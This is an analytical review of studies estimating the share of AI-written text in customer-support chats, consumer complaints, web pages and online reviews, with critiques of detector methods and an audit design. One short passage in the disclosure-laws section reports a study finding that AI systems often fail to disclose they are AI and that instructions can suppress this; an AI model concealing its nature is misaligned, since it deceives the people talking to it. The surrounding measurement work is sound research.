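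The 38% covers only cases where the assistant made a suggestion, so it is not the share of all replies that were AI text. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the assistant made no suggestion 30% to 40% of the time on normal days. If that share applies to individual messages, agents followed a suggestion in about 23% to 27% of their messages. Agents differed widely, and the middle half of their monthly rates ranged from 23% to 50% of suggestions.

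Agents probably wrote some of those messages themselves. The assistant's maker counted a suggestion as followed even if the agent typed something very similar by hand. An agent who always writes "Happy to help" would be counted as following the AI whenever it suggested that phrase.

These agents were sending customers text written by GPT-3 well before ChatGPT existed. A researcher who tested a detector on this company's 2021 chats, using the common assumption that text from before ChatGPT is human-written, would therefore count some correct flags as false positives.

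On Taobao, the new agents who had the assistant sent an unedited suggestion in 17.1% of chats and an edited one in 4.4%. These figures include chats where a person typed all but one of the agent's messages. In an example from Ni and colleagues, the assistant offers two lines, one to identify the problem and one to propose a solution. If agents sent two such messages, out of their usual 12, in each chat where they used the assistant's suggestions, about 4% of all their messages would be AI text.

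The system that ran whole chats handled 11,069 of them. In 65% of them, a person took over, most often because the customer needed something the AI couldn't do. If every eligible chat on the site had gone through this system, AI would have written the firm's side of about 2% of chats from start to finish, and nearly 4% would have passed from AI to a person. Neither figure includes customers whose problem Taobao's older chatbot had already solved.

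Alibaba gave both tools to all its agents immediately after the trials. Models have also improved greatly since 2024, so AI text is probably much more common on Taobao now. No later figures are available to confirm this.

### Companies' claims and the number of jobs

Companies sometimes announce how much of their support work AI does. In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month. In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive said the company was recruiting people for customer service again, after its focus on cutting costs had lowered quality. *Where will call center workers go*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, mentions a few other prominent companies that laid off call centre workers and soon rehired them.

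Klarna's assistant may still handle as many chats as it did before the company's reversal, since Klarna could hire people for difficult cases and leave most routine ones to AI. The original claim is also hard to interpret as a measure of text because it counts chats. A customer who asked the assistant one question would count as much as someone who spent an hour with an agent.

Employment figures cover far more companies. According to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), the number of call centre workers worldwide is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. It has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after not doing so in any of the previous 62. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

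In the Philippines, by contrast, *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) reports an industry group's figure of 1.68 million full-time workers, about 4% more than before, even as companies there used more AI. Easier service in other languages, made possible by AI, may partly explain this. Emma Harrington, an economist quoted by Fortune (2026), suggests that such tools may help companies move work between countries.

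The number of support jobs is therefore a poor measure of how much support text is written by AI. At the software company, the assistant helped agents solve 15% more problems per hour, so the company would need about 13% fewer agents to handle the same number of problems. If better service attracted 15% more enquiries, it would need as many agents as before, even though perhaps a quarter of their messages would be AI text.

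Jobs can also disappear without any AI text entering support chats. IT-Online reports that in an early 2026 Gartner survey of 3,566 customers, respondents were about three times as likely to use outside AI tools as a company's own chatbot to resolve a service problem. If ChatGPT tells someone how to reset her router, she never contacts her internet provider. Besides, many call centre workers answer the phone and write little to customers.

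Surveys of workers address the question more directly. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers which of ten typical tasks for their occupation they did regularly and which they used AI for. Such answers can show how many support agents use AI to respond to customers, but not how much of the resulting text a model wrote, and they leave out chatbots that reply without an agent.

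### Disclosure laws

Laws that require chatbots to identify themselves offer limited help in counting them, because the requirements don't cover every case. Since 2019, California has banned undisclosed bots only when they are used to mislead people about their artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. A 2024 Utah law requires businesses to disclose that a customer is dealing with generative AI if the customer asks. The European Union's AI Act is broader. It requires AI systems to be designed so that people know they are interacting with one, unless this is obvious, and set August 2026 as the start date for this requirement.

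These rules lead companies to put notices on screens, but none requires them to report how many chats their AI handles. The rules also target systems that talk to customers directly, so they probably don't cover human agents who send replies suggested by a model. Even full compliance would therefore leave much AI text unlabelled.

Asking a chatbot whether it is an AI is also unreliable. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) tested whether AI systems disclose what they are and found that disclosure failed in common uses and that instructions could easily suppress it.

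Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, receives very few complaints about firms' use of AI, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow. That may only mean customers don't notice the AI or don't object to it. The ombudsman has asked the financial regulator to clarify what records firms should keep, including for disputes where a customer's AI agent deals directly with a firm's chatbot.

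### Complaints written with AI

Customers use AI too, and their use has been estimated, though not recently. *The widespread adoption of large language model-assisted writing across society* applies its mixture estimator to 687,241 complaints about financial companies sent to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The estimated share of AI text was 1.5% before ChatGPT's release, which must be almost entirely error. It reached 15.3% in August 2023 and 17.7% in August 2024.

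The estimator slightly overestimates the AI share in this kind of text. In test mixtures of old complaints and generated ones, it gave 17.1% when the true share was 15%, and 19.4% when it was 17.5%. Judging by these tests, the 17.7% estimate corresponds to a true share of nearly 16%. But the researchers consider their results a lower bound, because the method can miss AI text that people have edited heavily or text from models that imitate human writing well. The tests don't show how much of this harder-to-detect text there was.

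The estimates for 2024 differ by place:

| Complaints grouped by | Higher share | Lower share |
|---|---|---|
| State | Arkansas: 29.2%; Missouri: 26.9% | West Virginia: 2.6%; Idaho: 3.8% |
| Type of area | Highly urban: 18.2% | Less urban: 10.9% |
| Area's share of residents with a degree | Below the state median: 19.9% | Above the state median: 17.4% |

The researchers suggest that small samples may partly explain the extremes among states, but sample size is unlikely to explain the whole gap. West Virginia had 2,010 complaints and Missouri had 16,807, so random variation in who complained should move either estimate by only a percentage point or two. A few people or firms that submit many similar complaints could have a much larger effect, because hundreds of near-copies add little information beyond the first. Removing the near-copies and repeating the analysis would show whether the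 differences between states are real.

The higher rate of AI use in less educated areas is surprising, because educated people have usually taken up new technology first. The gap also appeared within highly urban areas, where the rate was 21.4% in less educated neighbourhoods and 17.8% in more educated ones. This may mean that chatbots help people who find formal letters difficult. However, the data are for neighbourhoods, not individuals, so the people using AI in less educated areas could still be the graduates who live there.

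There seems to be no newer estimate for these complaints, and two more years of adoption could have changed the share considerably. The Financial Ombudsman Service said in 2026 that both consumers and their professional representatives were using AI in disputes, but that statement doesn't include a share. Complaints are also a poor guide to support chats, because people have more reason to use a chatbot to write a formal complaint than to ask "where is my parcel?"

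### An audit that could settle the question

An audit would start with a random sample of firms, including small ones, from a business register. Trained shoppers would contact each firm's support service with scripted problems, some routine and some awkward, at different times of day. They would save every message and note any AI label, the delay before each reply and any handover to a person.

The contacts would have to go to the real service. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) discusses testing a copy of a company's chatbot, which is faster and probably cheaper. A copy may help measure how well a chatbot answers, but it can't be used to measure how often a person answers instead.

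Contacting many firms a few times each would be better than contacting a few firms many times. Suppose 30% of chats contain AI text, and shoppers hold ten chats with each of 200 firms. If the 2,000 chats were independent, the standard error would be about one percentage point. If each firm always used the same system, auditors would learn no more from ten chats with a firm than from one, and the standard error would be over three points.

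The shoppers' own judgement of who wrote the replies would not be enough to identify AI text. In an experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 98% of the participants who saw no AI label said they had talked to a chatbot. But all of them had talked to one, so the result doesn't show how often people would mistake a human agent for a chatbot.

Some firms would therefore need to share their logs of the same chats, with each message marked as a template, an unedited AI suggestion, an edited one or an agent's own typing. Comparing the shoppers' judgements with the logs would give the shoppers' error rates. For example, shoppers might recognise 80% of the chats with AI text and wrongly suspect 10% of the others. If they suspected 45% of chats at the firms without logs, the corrected share there would be (45 − 10) / (80 − 10), or 50%. This assumes that the shoppers'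 error rates are the same at both groups, although firms with something to hide might be less willing to share logs.

The logs would also show what real customers ask. On Taobao, only 5.8% of chats were suitable for the AI system, so a script of only simple refund requests would greatly overstate the system's role. The auditors could weight each scripted problem by how often customers raise it, then report AI text separately as a share of chats, messages and words.

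## How much AI text is on the little-visited web

Visokay and colleagues tested 5.1 million web pages for AI text, using 71 Common Crawl archives made between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that in August 2026, 23.6% of pages with at least 500 characters of text contained AI text. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from February 2023 to January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

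For each archive, they sorted domains into six tiers by PageRank, sampled domains from each tier, and picked random pages from each sampled domain. They took every domain in the most-linked tier, because a random draw of 20,000 domains would usually miss all of them.

| Tier | Examples | Share of domains | Share of pages | Pages with AI text, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most-linked | WordPress.org, the Internet Archive, Harvard | 0.001% | 2.7% | 11.6% |
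| Three middle tiers | Utah Bar Association, Volkswagen Japan | 1% | 26.7% | 13.2% in the most-linked of the three |
| Two least-linked tiers | A German hair salon, a French roofing contractor | 99% | 70.5% | 27.5% in the least-linked of the two |

AI text is more common in each tier than in the one above it. The pattern hardly changes when the researchers give every tier the same mix of languages, page lengths and domain types.

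Since December 2021, the prevalence of AI text has risen by 24 percentage points in the two least-linked tiers and by 16 points in the others. The two least-linked tiers account for 79% of the total growth, but they also hold 70.5% of the pages, so they would have accounted for most of it even if AI text had spread equally fast everywhere.

The share of pages with AI text varies more by type of domain than by tier. AI text was on 29.5% of .com pages, 14.6% of .org pages and about 6% of .edu and .gov pages. It was also about twice as common on pages of 300 words or more as on shorter ones. The true gap is probably smaller, because the researchers assume that detectors catch AI text equally well at every length, but detectors tend to miss more of it in short texts.

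### From flags to an estimate

The formula for correcting a flag rate works for one detector with known error rates. Visokay and colleagues extend it to two detectors, Open Pangram and Binoculars, whose error rates vary with the kind of page. Their method has six steps:

1. They group pages by language, length, link tier and type of domain.
2. They measure how often each detector flags pages in 30 archives from before 2022, when almost every flag was an error.
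3. They measure how often each detector catches AI text in benchmark collections.
4. They let each error rate shift once after 2021, since the detectors may behave differently on newer pages.
5. They find the prevalence in each group and month that best explains the flags, assuming that similar groups have similar prevalence.
6. They average the groups, weighting each by the number of pages it has in the archive.

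The core equation gives the probability of each combination of verdicts. For a page that both detectors flag, it is:

> P(both flag) = θ × s₁ × s₂ + (1 − θ) × f₁ × f₂

Here θ is the prevalence in the page's group, s₁ and s₂ are the detectors' sensitivities, and f₁ and f₂ are their false-positive rates. If a detector doesn't flag the page, 1 − s and 1 − f replace its s and f. With a single detector, the equation is the same as the earlier formula for the flag rate.

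Suppose 20% of pages contain AI text. One detector has a sensitivity of 70% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and the other has 40% and 3%. Both would flag the same 5.7% of pages, and 98% of those would contain AI text. Only the first would flag another 12.3%, and 68% of those would contain AI text. A good second detector therefore helps to separate AI text from false positives.

The equation multiplies the two detectors' rates together, so it assumes that they make mistakes independently. They do so on old human-written text, where both flagged the same 5,278 of 1.77 million English pages, close to the 5,422 expected by chance. But they tend to miss the same AI-written documents, which the researchers argue makes the estimate somewhat too low.

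### Where the estimate is weakest

The 23.6% estimate rests almost entirely on Open Pangram, because the second detector, Binoculars, adds almost nothing on real web pages. Binoculars caught between 36% and 73% of the AI text in the English benchmarks used for calibration, but the fitted model implies that it catches only about 18% on recent web pages. Of the pages that Open Pangram flagged in the latest archives, Binoculars flagged 8% to 13%. He, Govindan and colleagues found that Binoculars misses text from the newest models, which may partly explain these low rates.

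Nobody knows how much AI text Open Pangram misses on the web. In English benchmarks it had not trained on, its sensitivity ranged from 66% to 100%. The published diagnostics imply that the fitted model's estimate of this sensitivity was about 93% for recent English pages. On RAID, a large benchmark made mostly with models from around 2023, Open Pangram caught 72% of AI-generated text. If it also catches 72% on the web, and wrongly flags 3% of human pages, the share of English-only pages with AI text would be about 43% instead of the reported 32.8%.

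Bilingual pages cause the opposite problem, a high rate of false positives. These pages, on which Common Crawl detects English and at least one other language, make up a quarter of the total. Open Pangram flagged 28.5% of those from before 2022, compared with 4.5% of English-only pages from the same period. The false positives cluster on particular sites, so the detector may be reacting to page templates instead of prose.

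The estimated AI share of bilingual pages is 20.2%, but the detector wrongly flags so many of these pages that a small error in its assumed false-positive rate would change the estimate substantially. If that rate has since fallen to 25%, the same flags would imply a share of about 24%, and if it has risen to 32%, about 16%. Either change would move the overall figure by roughly one point.

The estimate for pages with no English is 17.0%, but it ranged from 13.3% to 18.4% as the researchers varied their assumptions. The sensitivity used for these pages was measured on text that models wrote around 2023, in only some of the web's languages.

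The most important assumption is that the error rates shift only once. A rise in flags after 2021 could mean more AI text or more false positives, and the researchers can't separate the two using the web data alone. In a small pilot, they let the false-positive rate drift from month to month, and the estimate for the end of the period fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. Their main variants with a single shift all gave between 22.3% and 24.2%. A variant with no shift gave 27.7% but fitted the data much worse.

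The official 95% interval, from 22.9% to 24.4%, doesn't account for this disagreement between assumptions. It is also probably too narrow, because its calculation treats pages from the same site as independent within each group. The model also estimates prevalence at about 2% in December 2021, when there was hardly any AI text online, which is a small sign of remaining error.

### Why Pew's figure is much lower

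In July 2026, a month before the last of those archives, Bestvater and colleagues at the Pew Research Center also used Common Crawl and Open Pangram but found AI text on only 10% of English pages. Visokay and colleagues estimate 32.8% for English-only pages. A month of growth explains less than one percentage point of the difference.

The Pew researchers didn't correct for the AI text their detector missed, but the correction is too small to explain the gap. The table applies the usual formula to their 10% flag rate, using their false-positive rate of about 1%.

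| Assumed sensitivity | Corrected share of English pages |
|---|---|
| 93% | 9.8% |
| 72% | 12.7% |
| 66% | 13.8% |
| 28% | 33% |

For the true share to be 33%, Open Pangram would have to miss more than 70% of AI text, twice the share it missed in its worst English benchmark. The Pew researchers also ran the commercial Pangram 3.3 on 62,370 of their pages and got broadly similar totals. Correcting for detector errors makes little difference to the other study's result either. With a sensitivity of 93% and a false-positive rate of 3%, a prevalence of 32.8% corresponds to a flag rate of about 33%. The two studies' flag rates therefore differ even before correction.

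Much of the gap probably comes from the minimum text length. Visokay and colleagues require 500 characters of main text, and only 58% of the pages in the archives have that much. The Pew researchers report no minimum, so a login page or a photo gallery would count as a page without AI text. If the short pages stayed in the total and the detector flagged none of them, the 33% flag rate would fall to 19%.

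The studies also run the detector on different text. Visokay and colleagues use software to extract each page's main text, while the Pew researchers use all the text on the page, including menus and footers. If a roofer's page has 200 words from a chatbot and 300 words of menus, addresses and cookie notices, the full page could easily score lower than the 200 words alone.

Finally, the thresholds differ. The Pew researchers chose their cut-off of 0.2 to match Pangram 3.3. Visokay and colleagues set theirs so that the detector flagged 1% of human text in a benchmark, which may be a looser standard on web pages.

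Pages from before 2022 can help check this explanation because they contain almost no AI text. The larger study flagged about 3% of English-only pages from that period, after weighting the tiers by their number of pages. Including short pages would lower that to about 2%, still twice Pew's 1%. The same steps reduce the recent figure from 33% to 19%, again about twice Pew's. The similar ratio on human and AI text suggests that the extraction method and the threshold make Pew's count stricter for both.

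Visokay and colleagues reach a similar result, calculating that their detector would flag 13% to 19% of all English pages without text extraction. They say this range brackets Pew's 10%, but the whole range is above 10%. Running both studies' choices on the same few thousand pages would show how much each choice contributes to the difference.

Pew's figure is closer to the chance that a random English web address leads to AI text, but it includes pages with almost no text, which people looking for information rarely want. If all the pages Pew flagged passed the 500-character test, they would make up about 17% of the pages that pass. A reasonable range for the AI share of English pages with at least a few paragraphs is therefore about a sixth to a third.

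The studies agree more closely on where AI text appears. In Pew's samples from the first half of 2026, the detector flagged 9.4% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages and about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. In both studies, AI text is about twice as common on .com as on .org. Pew's .edu and .gov figures are barely above the detector's error rate, so they provide little evidence of AI text there.

Bestvater and colleagues also found AI text on 35% of pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal and colleagues, 2026) gives the same percentage for newly published sites in the Internet Archive. If Pew's 35% held for all newer pages, and the detector flagged 1% of older ones, newer pages would make up only about a quarter of the archive. That is possible, but dated pages may also contain more AI text than undated ones, because blogs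 and news sites are more likely to carry a date than a dog walker's home page.

### Sites that are mostly machine-written

One business with a thousand AI-generated pages adds as much to a page count as a thousand businesses with one each, so He, Govindan and colleagues classify whole sites instead. Their system labels a site AI-generated only if most of its prose seems to be, so it usually doesn't label sites whose owners wrote the text and had a model polish it.

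Of 117,069 sites that Common Crawl archived between January 2020 and July 2026, 7.3% were mostly AI-generated. The share rose from 2.0% among sites first archived in late 2022 to 25.0% among those first archived in early 2025. It dipped in the second half of 2025 and was 20.9% for sites first archived in the first seven months of 2026.

He, Govindan and colleagues suspect that the dip from 25.0% to 20.9% reflects newer models, whose text their system often misses. They also warn that they have only 2,839 sites from 2026, but the standard error for a sample that size is less than one percentage point, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the dip. The dates are approximate because the researchers date each site from its earliest archived page in their sample.

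The system also can't assess the smallest sites. It needs 15 pages of continuous English prose, and only about 9% of the sites in the original sample had that many. A plumber's site with just a home page, a price list and a contact form would not be in the data.

Many older sites seem to have switched to AI text. For 34,172 sites, the researchers compared pages from before and after ChatGPT's release. On 14% of the sites, the newer pages looked clearly more machine-written. When they shuffled the dates at random, only about 1% of sites showed such a difference. One site that switched, employeebenefitscenter.net, kept the same author name and subject, but its posts became shorter and more formulaic.

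Some owners also take over abandoned addresses. CGS.org once belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies and later hosted generic posts on subjects from weather to tattoos. Other sites may still link to an old address, which could make the new content look more established than it is.

### Who makes these sites

Money is a common motive. He, Govindan and colleagues found a clear financial incentive, such as advertising or a service for sale, on 79.6% of the mostly AI-generated sites from Common Crawl and 59.9% of the others. The exact percentages are uncertain because a language model did much of the classification, using at most three pages per site.

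The group includes many ordinary businesses, such as plumbing and heating contractors, restoration firms and clinics. AI text on their sites is weak evidence about the quality of their work, though it may describe services or experience they don't have.

Other owners make money from visits. Sites that were mostly AI-generated were more likely than others to use Google's advertising service, AdSense (16.9% against 12.1%). They were less likely to ask for subscriptions or donations (3.1% against 8.6%) or to use newsletter software and similar audience-building tools (2.3% against 7.1%). He, Govindan and colleagues conclude that these sites tend to earn money from one-off visitors rather than regular readers. If so, their owners have less to lose when a visitor leaves disappointed.

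Some people run many mostly AI-generated sites. Websites that share an AdSense account send their advertising income to the same payee. Among sites with an AdSense account, 17.3% of the mostly AI-generated ones shared it with another site in the sample, compared with 8.8% of the others. This comparison misses owners who use a different account for each site and owners with only one site in the sample.

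The largest group had 18 sites and more than 290,000 posts under one account. Each site covered a narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every article to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait. A sample that counted every page equally would give this owner as much weight as tens of thousands of small businesses with a few pages each.

Another 32 nearly identical sites carried no advertising. They linked to customers of SAPE, a Russian network that sells links to people who want their sites to rank higher in search results. These sites don't need readers to be profitable because they make their money from links.

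### Growth in new articles and in the whole web

Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026) seems to contradict the finding that AI text is spreading faster. Graphite, a marketing agency, took 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl, each with at least 100 words and a publication date between January 2020 and March 2026. It averaged the results of three commercial detectors and counted the articles that were mostly AI text.

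The share of AI text reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two years, then stayed close to 50% from early 2025 to early 2026. This is well below the 90% of online content that Europol, in a 2022 report, expected to be AI-generated by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

The estimates count quite different things:

| Source | What it counts | Out of | Period | Share |
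|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages with AI text | Pages in all languages with at least 500 characters | August 2026 | 23.6% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages with AI text | English-only pages with at least 500 characters | August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Pages with AI text | English pages, no stated minimum length | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Pages with AI text | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
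| He, Govindan and colleagues | Mostly AI-generated sites | Sites with at least 15 pages of English prose | 2020 to July 2026 | 7.3% |
| He, Govindan and colleagues | Mostly AI-generated sites | The newest of those sites | January to July 2026 | 20.9% |
| Graphite | Articles that are mostly AI text | New English articles of at least 100 words | January to March 2026 | 49.9% |

A level share among new articles is compatible with a rising share across the web, because new pages keep replacing older ones. Roughly:

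> yearly rise = fraction of pages replaced × (AI share of new pages − AI share of all pages)

Suppose 10% of all pages contain AI text, half of new pages do, and a quarter of pages are replaced each year. The share would rise by 10 points in the first year, to 20%, and by 7.5 points in the second. So the overall share can keep rising even if the share among new pages stays the same, but the rise should gradually slow.

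Visokay and colleagues instead found that the share of English-only pages containing AI text grew faster after January 2025, by 10.8 points a year compared with 6.7 before. If Graphite's figures held for all new English pages, the fraction of pages replaced each year would have had to rise from about a quarter to about two-fifths. If it had stayed at a quarter, about two-thirds of new pages in the later period would have had to contain AI text.

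Several explanations could reconcile the two trends. AI text may still be spreading on pages that Graphite leaves out because they aren't articles, such as a clinic's list of treatments. Site owners may be rewriting old pages with AI. Graphite also excludes articles in which a model edited only a small part of the text, while the other study includes some of them. And sites that use AI may publish more. Among sites in Bing's search results, He, Govindan and colleagues found that the typical mostly AI-generated site gained new pages 2.3 times as fast after ChatGPT's release as before, while the rate at other sites fell.

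Detector errors could also explain part of the difference. Graphite's detectors missed at most 4.9% of the test articles from each of three recent models. But Graphite ran Pangram in April 2026, a month before the version 3.3 update for newer models. If the detectors were missing a growing share of AI text, the true share among new articles would still be rising. Some of the faster growth across the web could also come from an increase in false positives.

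Pew's data support the faster growth, though they come from the same free detector. The flag rate on .com pages rose by about one percentage point every six months from 2023 to 2025, then by 2.7 points in the first half of 2026. Bestvater and colleagues also counted words and punctuation on pages published since ChatGPT's release. Between the first halves of 2024 and 2026, em dashes became about twice as common, while the frequency of a set of words that models favour, including "delve" and "pivotal", hardly changed. Newer models may use more dashes and fewer of those words, so these counts don't show whether the growth of AI text sped up.

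### Whether few links means few readers

If people rarely visit the least-linked pages, readers will meet less AI text than a count of pages suggests. Visokay and colleagues define a second estimate that weights pages by PageRank, but report no result for it in the text. A rough calculation from their other figures, weighting the tiers' AI prevalence in August 2026 by their shares of PageRank exposure (30% for the most-linked tier and 21% for the least-linked), gives between 16% and 21%. The most likely value is about 19%, assuming that prevalence in the remaining tiers is consistent with the overall 23.6%.

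Weighting by links therefore lowers the estimate by only about five percentage points. A random surfer would still see AI text on nearly one in five pages. But real people don't click on links at random, and PageRank can overestimate or underestimate a page's readership.

Each page gets the score of its whole domain, so an unread page on a large platform counts as well-linked. Sites can also buy links, as the SAPE group shows, and raise their score without gaining readers. A dog walker's site may have almost no links but plenty of customers who found it through a map, a leaflet or a friend.

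Search engines are probably the main way people reach pages that few other pages link to. In 2025, He, Govindan and colleagues searched Bing for 10,000 titles from the how-to site wikiHow and collected the first 20 results for each. Of the 18,169 sites they could classify, 13.6% were mostly AI-generated. At least one such site appeared in the top ten for 44% of the searches and in the top 20 for 64%.

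Bing ranked these sites only slightly lower than others, with a median rank of 12 against 11. This comparison leaves out every site ranked below the top 20, so it doesn't show that Bing treats AI text and human text equally. Still, it shows that a person looking for instructions will often come across a mostly AI-generated site.

Google may be stricter. According to Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, AI-generated articles made up 14% of the articles ranking in Google Search, where they tended to appear lower down, and 18% of those cited by the chatbots ChatGPT and Perplexity. If half of all new articles are mostly AI text, a human-written article is about six times as likely to rank in Google as an AI-generated one. That ratio is very rough, because search results also include older articles, most of which people wrote.

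Graphite, which sells advice on search rankings, did not measure how many people read the articles, but it suspects that AI-generated ones get less traffic than human-written ones. The search results are consistent with this, but they don't show that the least-linked part of the web goes unread. Someone comparing three roofers in a small town may read all three websites closely, even if hardly anyone else does.

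## What the estimates mean for people who rely on this text

The harm from AI text depends on how it differs from what people would otherwise have read, so a prevalence figure alone can't show whether anyone is worse off. If a quarter of roofers' websites contain AI text but describe the work as accurately as before, customers lose little. But suppose 5% of the claims on human-written pages are false, compared with 10% on AI pages. If 35% of pages were AI text, the overall share of false claims would rise from 5% to 6.75%.

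### Six criticisms of AI text

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested six common criticisms of AI-generated text using pages from the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that keeps copies of websites. For each of 33 months between August 2022 and May 2025, they aimed to sample 10,000 addresses new to the archive, with at most one per site. They ran Pangram, an AI-text detector, on the longest paragraph of each English page and dropped pages where that paragraph had fewer than 100 words. Pangram classified about 35% of the remaining pages from mid-2025 as AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from almost none before ChatGPT's release.

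Some pages may have been online for years before the archive first copied them, which would make the 35% estimate too low for new pages. The 100-word rule probably raises the estimate, because AI text is more common on longer pages.

The researchers also asked 853 US adults about the criticisms, with about 300 answering each question. They then checked whether a measure of each problem rose or fell with the monthly share of AI text.

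| Criticism | Adults who agreed | What the researchers measured | Correlation with AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The range of ideas is shrinking | 60.9% | Similarity in meaning between pages | 0.47 (p = 0.004) |
| False information is more common | 75.1% | Share of claims that fact-checkers refuted | −0.19 (p = 0.27) |
| Writing is artificially cheerful | 72.0% | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 (p = 0.0003) |
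| Articles link to fewer sources | 69.9% | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 (p = 0.48) |
| Text is longer but has less content | 60.7% | How far a file-compression program shrinks the text | −0.02 (p = 0.89) |
| Individual styles are disappearing | 83.0% | Three-letter sequences that pages share | 0.24 (p = 0.17) |

The published answers to the question about false information add up to 110%, so at least one of those figures is wrong.

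The evidence supported only the criticisms about ideas and cheerfulness. The effect on ideas seems small. On a scale where 1 means identical meaning, the average similarity between two pages was 0.070 for AI text and 0.053 for other text. If an AI page and a human page differ as much as two human pages do, a 35% share of AI text would raise the overall average similarity by only about 4%. The difference in tone was much larger, with average positivity scores of 0.70 for AI text and 0.34 for other text.

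The share of AI text grew over the period, so anything else that grew would also correlate with it. Comparing AI pages with other pages avoids this problem, but the two groups may cover different subjects. For example, sites that are mostly AI-generated more often sell something, and sales copy is cheerful whether a person or a model writes it.

The test for false information was so small that it could detect only a very large effect. GPT-4o-mini picked out up to five factual claims per page, and 50 people each checked the claims from five pages. That is about eight pages a month, or at most 38 claims. Even if the true error rate were always 5%, the monthly figure would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. By a rough calculation, the test would have an even chance of a significant result only if about 20% of the claims on AI pages were false, compared with 5% elsewhere.

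Dolezal and colleagues also counted a claim as false only if a checker found evidence against it. People can look up a national statistic, but hardly anyone could refute a dog walker's claim to have 20 years' experience. The fact-check of American newspapers is better evidence on accuracy. It found errors far more often in AI-generated articles than in human ones, though it covers only one kind of text.

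The result for style is inconclusive too. With 33 months of data, a measured correlation of 0.24 is compatible with a true correlation of anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.5. Counting three-letter sequences could also miss repeated sentence patterns. Bestvater and colleagues found that one such pattern, "it's not just X, it's Y", became nearly three times as common on newer pages between 2023 and 2026, though it is still rare.

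### How readers react to AI reviews

Even accurate AI text could do harm if it makes readers distrust honest reviews. Knight and colleagues studied this using reader votes on Yelp and Amazon reviews. Compared with other reviews of similar rating, length and tone, reviews that ZeroGPT flagged after ChatGPT's release had about 0.9 fewer "useful" votes on Yelp, where the average was 1.3, and 4.6 fewer "helpful" votes on Amazon, where the average was 6.5.

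These gaps are probably overstated because the comparison includes older reviews, which have had more time to collect votes. A fairer test compares the same reviewers before and after the release. On Yelp, reviewers lost votes relative to others as ZeroGPT flagged more of their work. This loss appeared only among reviewers without an "Elite" badge. On Amazon, the estimated loss was about half as large and not statistically significant.

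ZeroGPT's errors make even the Yelp result hard to interpret. About two-thirds of the reviews it flagged after ChatGPT's release were probably written by people whose style resembles a chatbot's. Before the release, such reviews did no worse than others on Yelp. The flagged group's worse performance afterward means either that the AI-written minority did very badly or that readers had begun to distrust polished writing in general.

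Knight and colleagues ran three experiments to separate the effect of AI writing from the effect of suspecting it. In the first, 292 people rated Yelp reviews or ChatGPT's rewrites of them on a seven-point scale. The researchers told some readers that the customer had written the review and others that ChatGPT had, regardless of which was true. Human reviews scored 1.5 points lower for usefulness and 2.5 points lower for authenticity when readers thought ChatGPT had written them. When readers believed a customer had written the reviews, they rated the rewrites about as highly as the originals.

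This shows that a chatbot's wording does not put readers off if they don't know a chatbot was used. It provides little evidence about invented reviews, because the chatbot rewrote reviews that people had written.

The second experiment used only human-written reviews but gave them different labels. Half of the 587 participants were also told that each review described a "verified in-person experience". The table shows how the usefulness ratings differed from those of unverified reviews labelled as the customer's own. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant.

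| What readers were told | Nothing about verification | Verified experience |
|---|---|---|
| The customer wrote it | 0 (baseline) | (+0.19) |
| The customer wrote it and ChatGPT edited it | −0.62 | (−0.13) |
| ChatGPT wrote it | −0.76 | (+0.09) |

Verification removed the penalty, which suggests that readers object mainly to the possibility that the experience is made up. But the main analysis left out ratings by readers who saw the verified label and still doubted that the reviewer had been there. The result applies to people who believe the label, so a site whose labels nobody trusts can't assume the same benefit.

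In the third experiment, 286 people read real Yelp reviews without labels. They were only 6.8 percentage points more likely to judge a review mostly AI-written when ZeroGPT had flagged it. Readers who suspected AI rated the flagged reviews lower on every quality, while those who didn't suspect it did not rate them significantly lower. Since people are poor at spotting AI text and ZeroGPT is often wrong too, some of these lower ratings must go to reviews that customers wrote entirely themselves.

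### When a detailed review costs nothing to write

A detailed review used to be some evidence that its writer had been a customer, because a customer could describe a boiler repair from memory while a faker had to invent it. Economists call such evidence a signal. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), a paper on how people judge others by their messages, summarises the theory's main prediction as being that signals are more credible when they are harder to produce.

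The cost has to be higher for fakers than for honest people. If posting a detailed review is worth some benefit b to its writer, only honest customers will write one when:

> cost to an honest customer < b < cost to a faker

Writing a detailed review takes almost no effort with a chatbot, so fakers write them too. Suppose 100 of a site's 1,000 reviews are fake. If 40% of honest reviews and 10% of fakes are detailed, only 10 of the 370 detailed reviews are fake, or 2.7%. If chatbots raise the detailed share to 80% for both kinds, 80 of the 800 detailed reviews are fake. That is 10%, the same as the share among all reviews, so detail no longer helps a reader tell which reviews are fake.

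Something like this has happened in hiring. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where applicants submit a short text and a price. Before language models, an application one standard deviation more tailored than average improved an applicant's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. Tailored applications also predicted who would finish the job successfully. After people adopted language models, employers gave much less weight to tailoring, and it no longer predicted success.

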